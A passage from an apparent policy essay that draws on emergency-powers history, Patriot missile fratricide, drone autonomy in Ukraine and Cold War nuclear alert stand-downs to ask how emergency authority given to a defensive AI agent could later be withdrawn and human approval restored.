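In a 2012 speech, Jeh Johnson, then the Pentagon's general counsel, proposed that the war against al-Qaeda would be over once the United States had killed or captured so many of its leaders and members that the group could no longer launch a strategic attack. President Obama said the following year that he wanted to narrow and eventually repeal the 2001 authorization for the war. But in 2014 his administration relied on it to fight the Islamic State, a group that had broken with al-Qaeda. Johnson's test covered al-Qaeda and its affiliates, but the president could still decide that a successor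 counted as the same enemy.

Emergency authority granted to fight a rogue AI could spread in the same way. If a utility suspends its approval rule "until the rogue AI is gone", someone will have to decide whether a modified copy is the same AI, and that person may want to keep the rule suspended.

In December 2025, Congress repealed the 1991 and 2002 authorizations for war against Iraq, 22 years after the fall of Saddam Hussein's government, the enemy in both wars. Although the original danger had passed, later administrations had continued to cite the 2002 authorization, including for the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

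### How many emergencies are in force

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between 1979 and June 2026. Its status notes show that 47 were clearly in force and 34 had ended, but the status of the other ten or so is unclear. Presidents replaced several of the 34 with new emergencies on the same subject, so fewer really ended. Presidents have still ended some emergencies, including the one behind American sanctions on South Africa, which lasted from 1985 to 1991, and the one on Liberia, which lasted from 2004 to 2015.

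The oldest emergency still in force dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. The hostages came home in January 1981, but Trump renewed the emergency in November 2026 because relations with Iran had not returned to normal and the two countries were still carrying out the agreements of 1981, according to the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026). Another emergency, on "significant malicious cyber-enabled activities", has continued since April 2015.

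Most of the 47 emergencies support economic sanctions. A 1977 law lets the president impose these in peacetime only after declaring an emergency, so the government has to keep the emergency in force to keep the sanctions. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) describes how presidents have long used emergency power as a standard tool of foreign policy. In such cases the label "emergency" is mainly a legal requirement, and keeping it is little evidence of how serious anyone thinks the danger is.

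A declaration can also outlast the powers that came with it. Obama ended the main provisions of an order on Iraq in 2014, but presidents have kept renewing the underlying emergency, most recently in May 2026. Counting declarations therefore overstates how much emergency power is in use.

Automatic expiry seems to work best for emergencies that nobody cares enough to renew. In May 2020, Trump declared an emergency over foreign equipment in the power grid. Biden suspended the order for 90 days in January 2021, and apparently no one formally ended or renewed the emergency. It should have lapsed that May under the one-year rule, without which it would have stayed in force.

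Congress has much less chance of ending an emergency that the president wants to keep. It could originally do so by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature. As Diamond explains, the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now effectively needs two-thirds of each house to overcome a veto. Courts often decline to review whether an emergency exists. In 2026 the Supreme Court did strike down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers, but on the ground that they exceeded what the law allowed. A month later Trump renewed one of the emergencies behind them.

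Congress ended the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023 through a resolution that Biden signed. He had already announced that the emergency would end in May, so the resolution moved the date up by a month.

### France makes its emergency powers ordinary

France declared a state of emergency on the night of November 13, 2015, when gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. A 1955 law from the Algerian War now allowed the authorities to search homes without a judge's permission and confine people to their homes without charge. They soon used these powers for other purposes too, placing 24 climate activists under house arrest during the climate conference in Paris that winter.

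Parliament had to approve each extension. On July 14, 2016, President François Hollande said that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and within a week parliament extended the emergency by six months. The plan to end the emergency can't have caused the attack, which came only hours after the announcement, but the attack made the plan politically impossible.

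France's state of emergency ended on November 1, 2017, although the danger remained. A man had killed two women at a Marseille railway station a month earlier. The government could let the emergency end because a law of October 30 had moved several emergency powers into ordinary law, so the police would keep them.

The new versions were weaker. Police now needed a judge's approval to search a home. Officials could no longer confine a suspect to a house. They could still restrict the suspect to an area, but it had to be at least as large as a municipality, and the restriction could last no more than 12 months in total. The four main powers were also due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent.

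This outcome partly confirms the argument for permanence, since powers that began in an emergency are now a lasting part of French law. But the rollback made a real difference to anyone whose home the police wanted to search. The equivalent for the grid company would be to give its agent permanent authority, under ordinary rules, to disconnect a substation, but restore the human check that the emergency grant had removed.

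### How Congress closed the old emergencies

Congress created the one-year limit after discovering how long emergencies could last without one. In 1972 the Senate set up a committee to study ending the emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War, and that the government was still using for the war in Vietnam. The committee found three more still in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). President Roosevelt declared one in 1933 to close the banks, and President Nixon declared the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Members of Congress seem to have been largely unaware of these three before the inquiry.

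The committee identified 470 legal provisions that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency, and found no process for ending the four proclamations automatically. It asked government agencies which powers they still needed, then proposed abolishing some, making others permanent and keeping the rest on standby for future emergencies.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 left the four proclamations formally in place but made the powers they had activated dormant after two years. A president who wanted those powers back would have to declare a new emergency. The House passed its version of the act by 388 votes to 5.

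Congress was able to end the emergencies partly because the bank panic, the fighting in Korea and the postal strike were long over, so hardly anyone could claim that the original dangers remained. The two-year delay gave agencies time to prepare, and Vietnam had made Congress less willing to leave such powers with the president. The inquiry may have mattered most, because Congress could hardly end emergencies it had forgotten. A company with hundreds of AI agents could likewise forget which limits it had lifted, and would need a complete list before it could restore them all.

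### How a surveillance power lapsed

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the FBI obtain court orders for business records in terrorism and intelligence investigations. The National Security Agency relied on it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. Congress gave the section an expiry date and had to vote again to extend it each time that date approached.

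Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, revealed the program in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members could read classified files, reviewed the program and reported in January 2014 that it had identified no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 but kept a narrower version of Section 215.

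That version lapsed on March 15, 2020. The House and Senate both passed bills to renew it, but the bills differed, Trump threatened a veto, and the House abandoned its final vote. The power ended because renewing it required a new law that its supporters failed to agree on, not because Congress had decided that the threat was over.

The loss was also modest. Investigators could still use Section 215 in investigations that began before it lapsed, and they kept subpoenas and an older, narrower power to demand records. A utility might similarly make rollback easier by letting its agent finish containing known intrusions under the emergency grant while applying the old rule to new ones.

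No rival state gained an advantage when French police again needed a judge's permission to search a home, or when the FBI lost Section 215. Terrorists might have benefited, but they had no similar limits to restore in return. The legal cases are therefore useful evidence about neglect, blame and expiry dates, but they don't show whether rivals would take advantage of a state that restricted its AI.

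### Gross and Ackerman on endings

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that the line between normal times and emergencies is largely an illusion. Governments extend measures introduced for a crisis, officials and the public get used to them, and courts accept them as precedents. In the next crisis, a government that wants to appear tough has to go further than these measures. Gross also observed that powers meant for a few dangerous people tend to spread to others, as later happened with the climate activists in Paris.

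Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed such ratchet arguments in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003). They pointed out that governments have often relaxed wartime restrictions, and that nobody had shown a mechanism that would reliably prevent them from doing so. The 34 American emergencies that ended support their view, as does Section 215, but a power that ends in one form may survive in another. Gross's account fits France better, although the French powers weakened as they became normal, which one wouldn't expect from his argument.

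Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes a way to force emergencies to end. The president could act alone for a week or two, after which a simple majority in Congress could extend the emergency for about two months. The next extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%, so a smaller and smaller minority could end the emergency. The Project On Government Oversight's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act* makes the milder proposal that Congress approve each yearly renewal. Emergencies would then lapse by default instead of continuing, but the required majority would never rise.

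The main objection to Ackerman's plan is that agreement among legislators may have little to do with the level of danger. A week after the Nice attack, the French emergency was eight months old, so Ackerman's rule would have required an 80% vote to extend it. The rule would not have stopped the extension, which the National Assembly had just passed by 489 to 26, or about 95%. In a long quiet period, the rule could instead end a power that was still preventing attacks, because a fifth of the legislators could block its renewal. Ackerman might reply that the power's supporters would then have to justify it as ordinary law, as France eventually did.

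The grid company could require stronger evidence for each extension instead of a larger share of votes. The head of operations might suspend the human approval rule for the first month. A second month would require a drill showing that human approval was too slow, and a third would require an outside examiner to repeat the drill and get the same result. If the operators approved actions fast enough in a drill, the rule would return even if the attacker was still at large.

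## Automatic fire in air defense and autonomy in drones

In the legal cases, people held the emergency powers, but air-defense crews sometimes hand the decision to fire to a machine. In Iraq in 2003, American commanders took that decision back during the war, after Patriot, the Army's main missile-defense system, had shot down two friendly aircraft. Drones in Ukraine will probably be harder to restrict again, because jamming cuts the radio link a person would use to approve a strike.

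### Approval or veto

A Patriot battery's computers track the objects on its radar and classify them as friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft or various kinds of missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a switch determines whether the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it (semi-automatic mode) or fires unless an operator stops it (automatic mode). An Army field manual reproduced by Tehnomil (2016) lists identification as a separate setting, so a crew can let the computer identify targets but still decide when to fire.

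Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a warship against missiles only seconds away, can fire by itself or wait for a person's command. Nobody had activated the Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark when an Iraqi jet attacked it in 1987, and 37 sailors died, according to Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026). The inactive gun was one of several failures, since the crew had also not tracked the jet properly and an American radar plane had labeled it friendly.

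Air defense systems have an automatic mode mainly to handle mass attacks. Iraq's Al Samoud missile had a flight time of three to four minutes, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), and the radar needs part of that to detect and classify it. Suppose a crew has one minute left and needs 20 seconds to check and approve each shot. It can approve shots at three missiles, so if 12 arrive together, nine will get through before the crew can consider them. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, thinks even a single ballistic missile requires more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides.

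### Twelve years on automatic

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier American system meant to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, among friendly aircraft, where a mistake is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched to automatic fire to stop Iraq's Scud missiles. The Scud attacks ended with the war, but the Army kept relying on automatic fire. Hawley warned against this in 1992, without effect. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) writes that the Army moved from manual control to supervising a machine "by degrees", so there may never have been a single clear decision to reverse.

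The Army also overestimated what automatic fire had achieved. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that President George H. W. Bush credited Patriot with shooting down 41 of 42 Scuds. In 1992 a congressional panel concluded that Patriot had shot down no more than four of 47. According to Hawley, the Army's pride in Patriot after the war led to complacency and unwarranted trust in the automatic mode.

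Meanwhile, crews became worse at the work they would have to do if the Army restored human control, because the Army gave them less training and experience and taught them to concentrate on ballistic missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied over those 12 years. The emergency permission for automatic fire lasted because of neglect and misplaced confidence, even though there was no constant threat to justify it.

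### Two aircraft in ten days

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the jet's identification system had a fault and that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a limited picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

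The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. The crew still launched the missile themselves. They had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A company that restores its approval rule could have the same problem if its operators approve whatever the agent proposes.

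After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On April 2, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile over southern Iraq. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered a battery to bring its launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the battery was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

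An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The partial rollback failed because it depended on people remembering, in a few seconds, that a setting elsewhere was still on. The grid company would make the same mistake if it disconnected its agent from the substations but left it on automatic. Anyone who reconnected it, perhaps just to test the link, would also be letting it act.

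Some crews imposed limits on themselves. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television station, reports that the other F/A-18 in White's flight also appeared as a missile to a battery about 100 miles to the south. The battery's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the jet survived. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 missiles on its screen at once. It had the authority to fire, but its commanders held back because they no longer trusted the system.

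### What commanders withdrew, and for how long

The second shooting led to much stricter orders. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that commanders barred crews from putting their launchers on fully automatic. Hawley describes a broader change. The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, began requiring them to get its specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defense.

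| Restriction | Began | Lasted | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby | After March 23 | Until the order of April 2, for the battery that shot down the F/A-18 | Automatic mode, which could fire once launchers were ready |
| No fully automatic launcher modes | After April 2 | No clear end date | The automatic mode in Patriot's software |
| No firing without Air Force permission | After April 2 | Similar limits still applied in January 2017 | The Air Force's power to authorize a shot |

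So the restriction on who could authorize fire lasted almost 14 years, if not longer, which was far longer than the invasion. It is less clear how long the ban on automatic modes lasted, and nobody removed the mode itself. This is still a clear counterexample to the claim that no actor rolls back automation, because a military at war restored human control over a weapon and part of that decision became the normal rule.

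The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, supported the change. It judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because the system engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it protected and probably stopped them all. But Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, not a war in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board recommended more operator control, better identification equipment, and better links between air-defense systems.

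With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a very reliable system will make fatal mistakes. The board thought Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they made two million observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal misclassification, the expected number of shootdowns would be two. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have seemed much more tolerable.

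### Why withdrawal was possible

The lack of enemy missiles made the decision easier, but commanders were also lucky that no more came. Hawley writes that getting Air Force permission often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight. A crew could have switched the mode back in seconds, but it would also have needed that permission. Because no more missiles came, nobody found out what harm the delay could have done.

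Restricting Patriot could have led to many deaths. The MIT slides suggest that a missed missile might kill thousands of people, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. Suppose a missile that got through would kill 1,000 people and each mistaken shootdown would kill two. To offset the deaths from each extra missile it let through, the restriction would have to prevent 500 shootdowns, or five if the missile killed only ten people. Commanders could reasonably restrict Patriot if they thought another missile was very unlikely, or unlikely to carry a chemical warhead, but the low number of friendly deaths would not have justified the same order under heavy attack.

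Besides causing deaths, Patriot interfered with the air campaign. Trench Art, drawing on a history of the war by Benjamin Lambeth, reports that many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. Some had to drop decoys and maneuver to escape its radar. The day after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar in what the Air Force called an accident.

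Patriot put Air Force pilots at risk, and the Air Force could stop this harm because it controlled Patriot's permission to fire. The grid company's customers, by contrast, bear much of the harm from a mistaken disconnection but can't turn the agent off. Harm from an AI agent may also be less visible than a missing aircraft, especially if the company can blame an outage on the attacker.

Restoring human approval did not remove the risk of error. The Army added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests. People also make such mistakes without automatic fire. In March 2026, a Kuwaiti pilot mistook three American F-15s for enemy aircraft during an Iranian attack and shot them all down, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*. All six crew members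 survived. The harm from automation is only the harm beyond what people would cause in its place, which is harder to measure than the number of its victims.

### What is autonomous in Ukraine

A Patriot operator in Iraq sat a few feet from the controls, but the operator of an attack drone in Ukraine may be miles from the drone and depends on a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam. If the link fails, a drone that needs approval to attack can't get it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (War on the Rocks, 2025), by a former Pentagon official who worked on American policy for such weapons, argues that jamming has made AI-enabled weapons necessary.

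Whether autonomy is necessary depends on which task the AI does. A drone that loses its link may navigate by itself, follow a target that a person has already chosen and complete the attack, or search an area and choose the target itself. Jamming is a reason to automate all three tasks, but only the last removes the human decision about what to attack. Under the American definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention.

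Most publicly described use falls short of that. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked deep inside Russia with more than 100 drones. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Defense Executives Call for Unified Autonomy Standards*, people started the attack, and software handled navigation and timing and kept the drones out of each other's way. That description comes from executives at two military autonomy companies, who have a reason to emphasize the software, but even they call the operation semi-autonomous.

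By November 2026, armed drones that choose and strike targets independently had appeared in a few instances in conflict zones but were not widely used, according to activists cited in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The true extent of their use is uncertain, partly because a video of a drone strike looks the same whether a pilot or a program steered the drone. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

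It is hard to tell whether Russia and Ukraine are copying each other's autonomy, because jamming would push both armies toward it even if neither knew what the other was doing. Each does have a strong reason to copy, since an army whose drones stop working under jamming will lose more of them than an enemy whose drones don't. Both armies also resist jamming without autonomy by flying drones that unreel a fiber-optic cable behind them, which keeps a person in control. The cable limits range and can snag, so it can't replace autonomy everywhere, but there is less pressure to remove the operator where a cable is enough.

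### Whether a ceasefire would bring the operator back

A ceasefire would weaken the case for letting drones attack without human approval. With fewer attacks, each army would lose less by requiring a person to approve every strike. If jamming stopped too, the link needed for approval would work again. Mistakes would also become much more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 autonomous drones patrol a ceasefire line, and each has a one-in-100,000 chance a day of attacking something it shouldn't. They would make almost four mistaken attacks a year on average. Hardly anyone would notice these in the middle of the war, but during a ceasefire any one of them might restart the fighting.

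Both governments would therefore have good reason to withdraw permission for autonomous attacks, but much less reason to delete the software, because they would need it again on the first day of a new war. Commanders could store the drones with the software installed and restore permission with an order.

Neither side could easily check that the other had switched off its drones' targeting software, since a drone looks the same either way. A ceasefire could avoid this problem by limiting something observers can see, such as how close any armed drone may come to the line. That would also restrict piloted drones, so it would be a bigger concession, but inspectors could enforce it.

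Defensive drones would be the hardest to restrict. An army that expects a surprise attack by hundreds of drones has the same reason for automatic fire as a Patriot crew expecting a mass missile attack. It might accept human approval for strikes across the line but leave its interceptors on automatic over its own territory. That exception could be sensible if few friendly aircraft flew there, and it might last as long as the army feared another attack.

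### A permanent command for autonomous warfare

The United States may be the clearest example of a military learning from drone warfare in Ukraine. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply drones and robots for the whole military. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reported that he said Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

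The command does not exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Hegseth's memo sets out a plan to create it by October 1, 2027. The president can establish the command without a new law, but the Senate must confirm its leader, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. A Senate bill proposes a similar command with its own budget line and career paths.

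The Army is already preparing for lasting change. Its acting secretary ordered a matching Army command on October 1, along with drone and robotics specialists in all applicable units, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The Army staff must also work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six types of unit, including armor and aviation. Officers who build careers in these units and companies that supply them will have a reason to defend the units in peacetime.

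All this makes the capability more likely to be permanent, but it doesn't determine who approves an attack. The Army's list includes boats that deliver supplies and machines that clear minefields, which don't attack people. American policy doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though some autonomous weapons need two extra reviews by senior officials, one before development and one before use. The United States is therefore expanding autonomy under ordinary rules, not under emergency powers that would have to end. A future government could still tighten those rules or close a command. The Pentagon abolished the first US Space Command in 2002, and Trump re-established it in 2019.

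### Two years to draft international rules

Shared rules could reduce the disadvantage a country faces if it restricts its autonomous weapons while others do not. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to draft an international instrument on these weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference did not limit any weapon in the meantime or decide whether the eventual rules would require anyone to withdraw one.

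More than 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This is some evidence that a country under attack will consider limits that also bind its enemy, but it is fairly weak because Ukraine gave up nothing by taking this position while Russia was obstructing the talks. The United States also opposed binding rules, and any one country can block an agreement because the conference decides by consensus.

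The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restricting the rest. A system that fires only at incoming missiles could probably stay legal under limits on where and when crews use it, though the shooting down of the Tornado and the F/A-18 showed that a weapon meant to stop missiles can still kill people. Such an agreement could make automatic missile defense permanent while keeping a person in charge of attacks on soldiers.

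The weapons will probably arrive before the rules. The experts have until 2028, while the Pentagon wants its new command by October 2027 and the Army wants to field several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028. By the time governments have a text to vote on, the United States may have to give up weapons its units already have, whereas today it would only have to change its plans.

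## Nuclear alert: the bombers that stood down and the missiles that did not

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would strike first, yet each sometimes made its own nuclear forces less ready to fire. In 1968 the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. In 1991 it took the rest of its bombers and almost half its land-based missiles off alert, and the Soviet Union took similar steps eight days later. These stand-downs help show whether a rival takes advantage of the side that steps back first. The newer American land-based missiles stayed on alert, partly because officials feared that a rival would do so.

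### Ready to launch within minutes

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine in the Atlantic takes 10 to 15. Missiles in silos and bombers on runways are at known locations, so a surprise attack could destroy many of them before they left the ground. Suppose a country has 400 missiles in silos and an attack would destroy 90% of them. If the country waits, it has 40 left. It can use all 400 by launching before the enemy warheads arrive, but if the warning was false, it has started a nuclear war.

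Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought the command system was even more vulnerable than the missiles. A few dozen warheads aimed at headquarters and communications could have left the surviving forces without orders. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes how the United States adapted by letting senior officers order a nuclear attack in some circumstances and by preparing to launch on warning, firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands.

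In Blair's timeline of a Russian missile attack, satellites detect the launch within a minute and an officer starts briefing the president about nine minutes later. The president has to choose a response by minute 17 for crews to receive the order by minute 20. That leaves about eight minutes to hear the evidence, question it and decide. Missiles from a nearby submarine could land before the president had decided.

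### Permission to fire without the president

In the mid-1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a president's orders to its nuclear forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces President Eisenhower's response. In April 1956 he let air-defense forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved broader instructions that let certain top commanders respond to a major attack with nuclear weapons if they lacked the time or means to reach him.

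Burr (2001), who edited the declassified instructions, explains that if Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear ones. The authority was "effective only until it is possible" to communicate with the president or a successor. This clause limited how long a commander could act alone in one crisis, but the permission had no expiry date and would still apply in the next one.

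Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume the authority by accident. Even so, in January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate could start a nuclear war if he faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place, and President Johnson approved an updated version in 1964.

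In October 1968, Johnson narrowed the instructions for what commanders should do if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The earlier instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which was responsible and even if the attack was an accident. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, published the record of the meeting at which Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously recommended a change. The new instructions allowed commanders to order a limited response against the country that had attacked, and told them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

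The Soviet nuclear threat was much greater in 1968 than when Eisenhower first gave the permission. That seems to have been a reason to restrict the permission, because an automatic attack on everyone would have provoked a devastating reply. A growing threat can therefore make an emergency permission more dangerous to keep, if using it by mistake would be worse than responding late.

Accounts differ on when the last of these permissions ended. Knight-Boyle writes that it apparently ended in 1992, 36 years after the first one. That year, the commander of North American air defense lost a tightly restricted authority to use low-yield weapons. Blair, who spoke to many senior generals, writes that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed some delegation and that President Clinton and Defense Secretary William Perry withdrew it around 1993. But the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval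 for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements still existed.

Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognized that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also improved a commander's chances of reaching the president in time. The need for the permission fell even though Soviet missiles remained. The grid company would likewise need its grant less if alarms reached an operator sooner.

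Clinton and Perry left the launch codes at the command posts where the military had distributed them, so a president could restore the permission quickly. Blair thought that rising tension with Russia might well lead to reconsidering the withdrawal. The dispersed codes also left some risk of an unauthorized launch. A rollback is easier to accept but less complete when it withdraws a permission and leaves the means of acting on it in place.

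The Soviet Union could hardly have exploited the decision to narrow the instructions, because they were secret. The bombers are a better test of whether it would exploit such a decision, since the Air Force had publicized their flights.

### The flights that ended at Thule

In 1958 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, began keeping armed bombers in the air so that some would survive an attack on their airfields. As many as 12 flew at once, on 24-hour missions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011). During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the command flew up to 75 such missions a day, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later wrote about them with respect.

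Five of these bombers crashed between January 1961 and January 1968. One collided with its refueling plane over Spain in 1966 and lost four nuclear bombs. Damaged bombs leaked plutonium near the village of Palomares, and the Navy took 11 weeks to recover the one that fell into the sea. By then the command had cut the number of bombers in the air to four, because it had more Minuteman missiles in silos and better warning of an attack.

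On January 21, 1968, a fire broke out on a bomber near Thule Air Base in Greenland. Six of the seven crew members survived. The plane hit the sea ice, and its four nuclear bombs broke apart and scattered plutonium. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which banned nuclear weapons from its territory. The United States ended its nuclear-armed alert flights the next day.

Some of the planes kept flying without nuclear weapons. The bomber that crashed had been keeping watch over Thule's radar, which would have given early warning of a Soviet missile attack. Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* reports that the command was still planning monitoring flights in 1969, on a route that avoided Greenland. A company could similarly withdraw a defensive AI's permission to alter anything on a network but let it keep watching.

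The United States gave up little by ending the armed flights. If each of the last four bombers carried four bombs, as the one at Thule did, the command took 16 bombs out of the air and still had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos. Other bombers stayed on alert on the ground. Planners also created a program to raise the bombers' alert level again in an emergency, according to Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive.

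The Soviet Union did not attack after the armed flights ended, but their end had made an attack hardly more attractive, so the episode is weak evidence about how rivals treat a state that makes a real sacrifice. It is better evidence against the idea that readiness can only grow while a threat persists, because the Cold War lasted another two decades and the flights never became routine again.

### Eight days in 1991

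On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would take its strategic bombers off alert, along with the land-based missiles due for retirement under START, an arms treaty he had signed in July. He also withdrew many short-range nuclear weapons from ships and overseas bases. The next day Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the crews of 280 bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles to stand down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Orders Bombers Off Alert in First Stage of Nuclear Cuts* (1991). Cheney challenged the Soviet leadership to do the same.

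Mikhail Gorbachev answered on October 5. He took the Soviet heavy bombers and 503 land-based missiles off alert, put the bombers' weapons in storage, and promised his own cuts in short-range weapons.

Neither announcement was a treaty or gave the other side a right to inspect anything. Satellite photographs could show whether bombers were still parked for a quick takeoff, but not what was inside a weapons bunker. They showed even less about the missiles, since a closed silo looks the same whether or not its missile is ready to fire. START provided for inspections but did not take effect until December 1994, so for three years each government largely had to trust the other's statements about its missiles.

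People who can track a plane still may not know what it carries. During an American nuclear exercise in October 2026, anyone could follow B-52 bombers on public flight trackers, but the data did not show what weapons they carried, if any, as noted in International Business Times UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes' and B-52s*.

Gorbachev reciprocated instead of exploiting the American step, as a state would in the stag hunt but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. His government was short of money and had survived a coup attempt in August, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December, so he might have made some of these cuts even if Bush had done nothing. But his reply came so quickly and matched the American measures so closely that Bush's announcement very probably affected its timing and content.

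### What made it possible

Four conditions made the 1991 stand-down easier. The two governments no longer expected an attack from each other. Many of the weapons were surplus, since the Minuteman II was due for retirement and the United States kept 550 newer land-based missiles as well as its submarines. Each side could observe at least part of what the other did. Crews could reload the bombers within days if relations worsened.

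Comparing the stand-downs with the missiles that stayed on alert gives some idea of which conditions mattered most.

| American force | Good relations with Moscow? | Could other forces do the job? | Could Moscow see the change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed bomber flights, 1968 | No | Yes | Partly | Ended |
| Bombers on the ground, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Off alert |
| Minuteman II missiles, 1991 | Yes | Yes | Not at first | Off alert |
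| Newer land-based missiles, 1990s | Yes | Disputed | Hardly | Still on alert |

The 1968 stand-down happened without good relations, and the better relations of the 1990s were not enough to take the newer missiles off alert. In every stand-down, officials believed that other forces could do the same job. This pattern suggests that a defender will find it easier to restrict its AI if it first builds another defense that works under the old rules. But four decisions by one country can't establish a rule, and a government that wants to keep a weapon can usually find a reason why nothing else will do.

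### The case for taking the missiles off alert

Missiles on high alert can be launched within minutes, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) argues that this increases the chance of an accidental, unauthorized or mistaken launch. In November 1979, for instance, a training scenario on North American air defense computers looked to officers like a large Soviet attack. If high alert carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance over 50 years is about 5%.

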